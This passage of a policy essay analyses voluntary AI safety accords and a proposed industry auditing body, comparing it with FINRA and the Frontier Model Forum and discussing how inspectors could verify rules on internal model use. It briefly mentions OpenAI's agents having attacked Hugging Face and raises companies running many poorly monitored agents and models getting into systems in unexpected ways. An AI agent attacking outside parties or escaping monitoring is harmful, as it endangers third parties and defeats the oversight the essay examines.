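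The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says the four steps add little to what the companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had said they would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The Center thinks the signatories' promise to meet regularly on safety standards may matter more, if it eases their concerns about antitrust law.

Meta and Nvidia both signed, although their chief executives had reportedly helped stop the federal partnership about two months earlier. This suggests they objected to an outside body with authority over them and saw little threat in an accord without one.

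The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance.

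Deadlines help, because a journalist can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before the audit standards are due, and each company will apparently write its own standards. If Meta's are looser than Google's, both companies could get clean reports while doing quite different things. SAFA's planned standards would help, provided Meta accepted them.

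In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, joined six governments in another voluntary pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when something goes wrong. Google and Meta didn't sign, and nobody has explained how anyone would enforce the pledge.

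### Checks that need a verifier outside the industry

Outsiders can check some promises without a special auditor. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and a researcher who finds a jailbreak can show it to others. Rules about what a company does with a model on its own servers are much harder to check.

Many of the rules now under discussion apply to inference, the running of a trained model. Amodei, for example, has suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If a company agreed to this but put a few hundred copies of its new model to work on the next one after ten days, no customer would notice. The evidence would be the company's own logs of which model ran, on which machines and for what purpose.

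Rivals have good reason to distrust one another, because a company that cheats gains up to 80 days of research. They can't check for cheating by inspecting each other's servers, since an inspector from Google would learn a great deal about OpenAI's plans. OpenAI could instead give its logs to an independent inspector, who could compare them with records of how much computing the company had used, ask about any computing the logs didn't explain, and tell the other companies only whether OpenAI had kept the rule.

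A body like SAFA could employ that inspector, which would probably be enough to reassure the three founders about each other but would do less for everyone else. If all three companies ran hundreds of agents with poor monitoring, none of them would gain from having their own body report it. The danger would fall on outsiders like Hugging Face, which would have no say in choosing the inspector. A rule that protects the public from the whole industry needs a verifier who answers to someone outside it.

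FINRA's examiners can catch a broker who alters the books because the customer, the exchange and the clearing house also have records of each share sale. This verifier may have no outside records to check when a company runs a model for its own research. A cloud provider could sometimes supply them by recording how much computing a client used, but Google owns its data centres and would be keeping the records on itself. The verifier would need access to the machines or to meters that the company couldn't adjust.

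The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised are a good start, since a person with an employee's access can see things that never appear in a published report. But the companies grant this access and can withdraw it. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report is in much the same position as an auditor who expects to lose a client. A law could protect evaluators by making access compulsory and giving them a regulator to report to.

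### Whether SAFA would repeat the Forum

The strongest reason to be suspicious of SAFA is that the companies have announced something like it before. Three of the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum, which already works on best practices and standards, are behind SAFA. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that another organisation might not solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry about risks. Reports of SAFA came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which fits this criticism.

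On paper, though, SAFA would do things the Forum doesn't, such as writing incident-reporting rules and setting qualifications for auditors. The companies could have tried to give the Forum these jobs, but Meta has a seat on its board and Zuckerberg opposes the idea. Three willing companies can move faster by themselves, but the new body would start without the companies that most dislike being checked.

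The companies could also give SAFA more power than the Forum has without waiting for Congress. They could sign contracts that let it inspect them, publish what it finds and collect a large payment for a serious breach. To stop a member from resigning just before a bad report, the contracts could require a year's notice and keep the member's duties in force during that year. Courts enforce contracts like these between ordinary businesses, although lawyers would have to check whether any clause that delayed a product complied with antitrust law. Outsiders could also hold most of the seats on SAFA's board, as governors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it at FINRA.

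None of the reports mentions terms like these, and Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. If SAFA opens with a board of company policy staff and publishes guidance, its critics will have been right. A better sign would be a published finding that one of the three founders had broken a rule.

Even a well-designed SAFA would have no supervisor and no power over companies that don't join. Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create a new expert agency that enforces safety testing and also handles competition and data protection. Such an agency would solve both problems, but Congress has shown little sign of creating one soon. FINRA's history offers some encouragement for starting with a voluntary body, because brokers could stay out for 45 years before Congress made most of them join. But the SEC oversaw the brokers' association from the beginning. By the end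 of November, even Amodei, whose company is helping to plan SAFA, had written that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."
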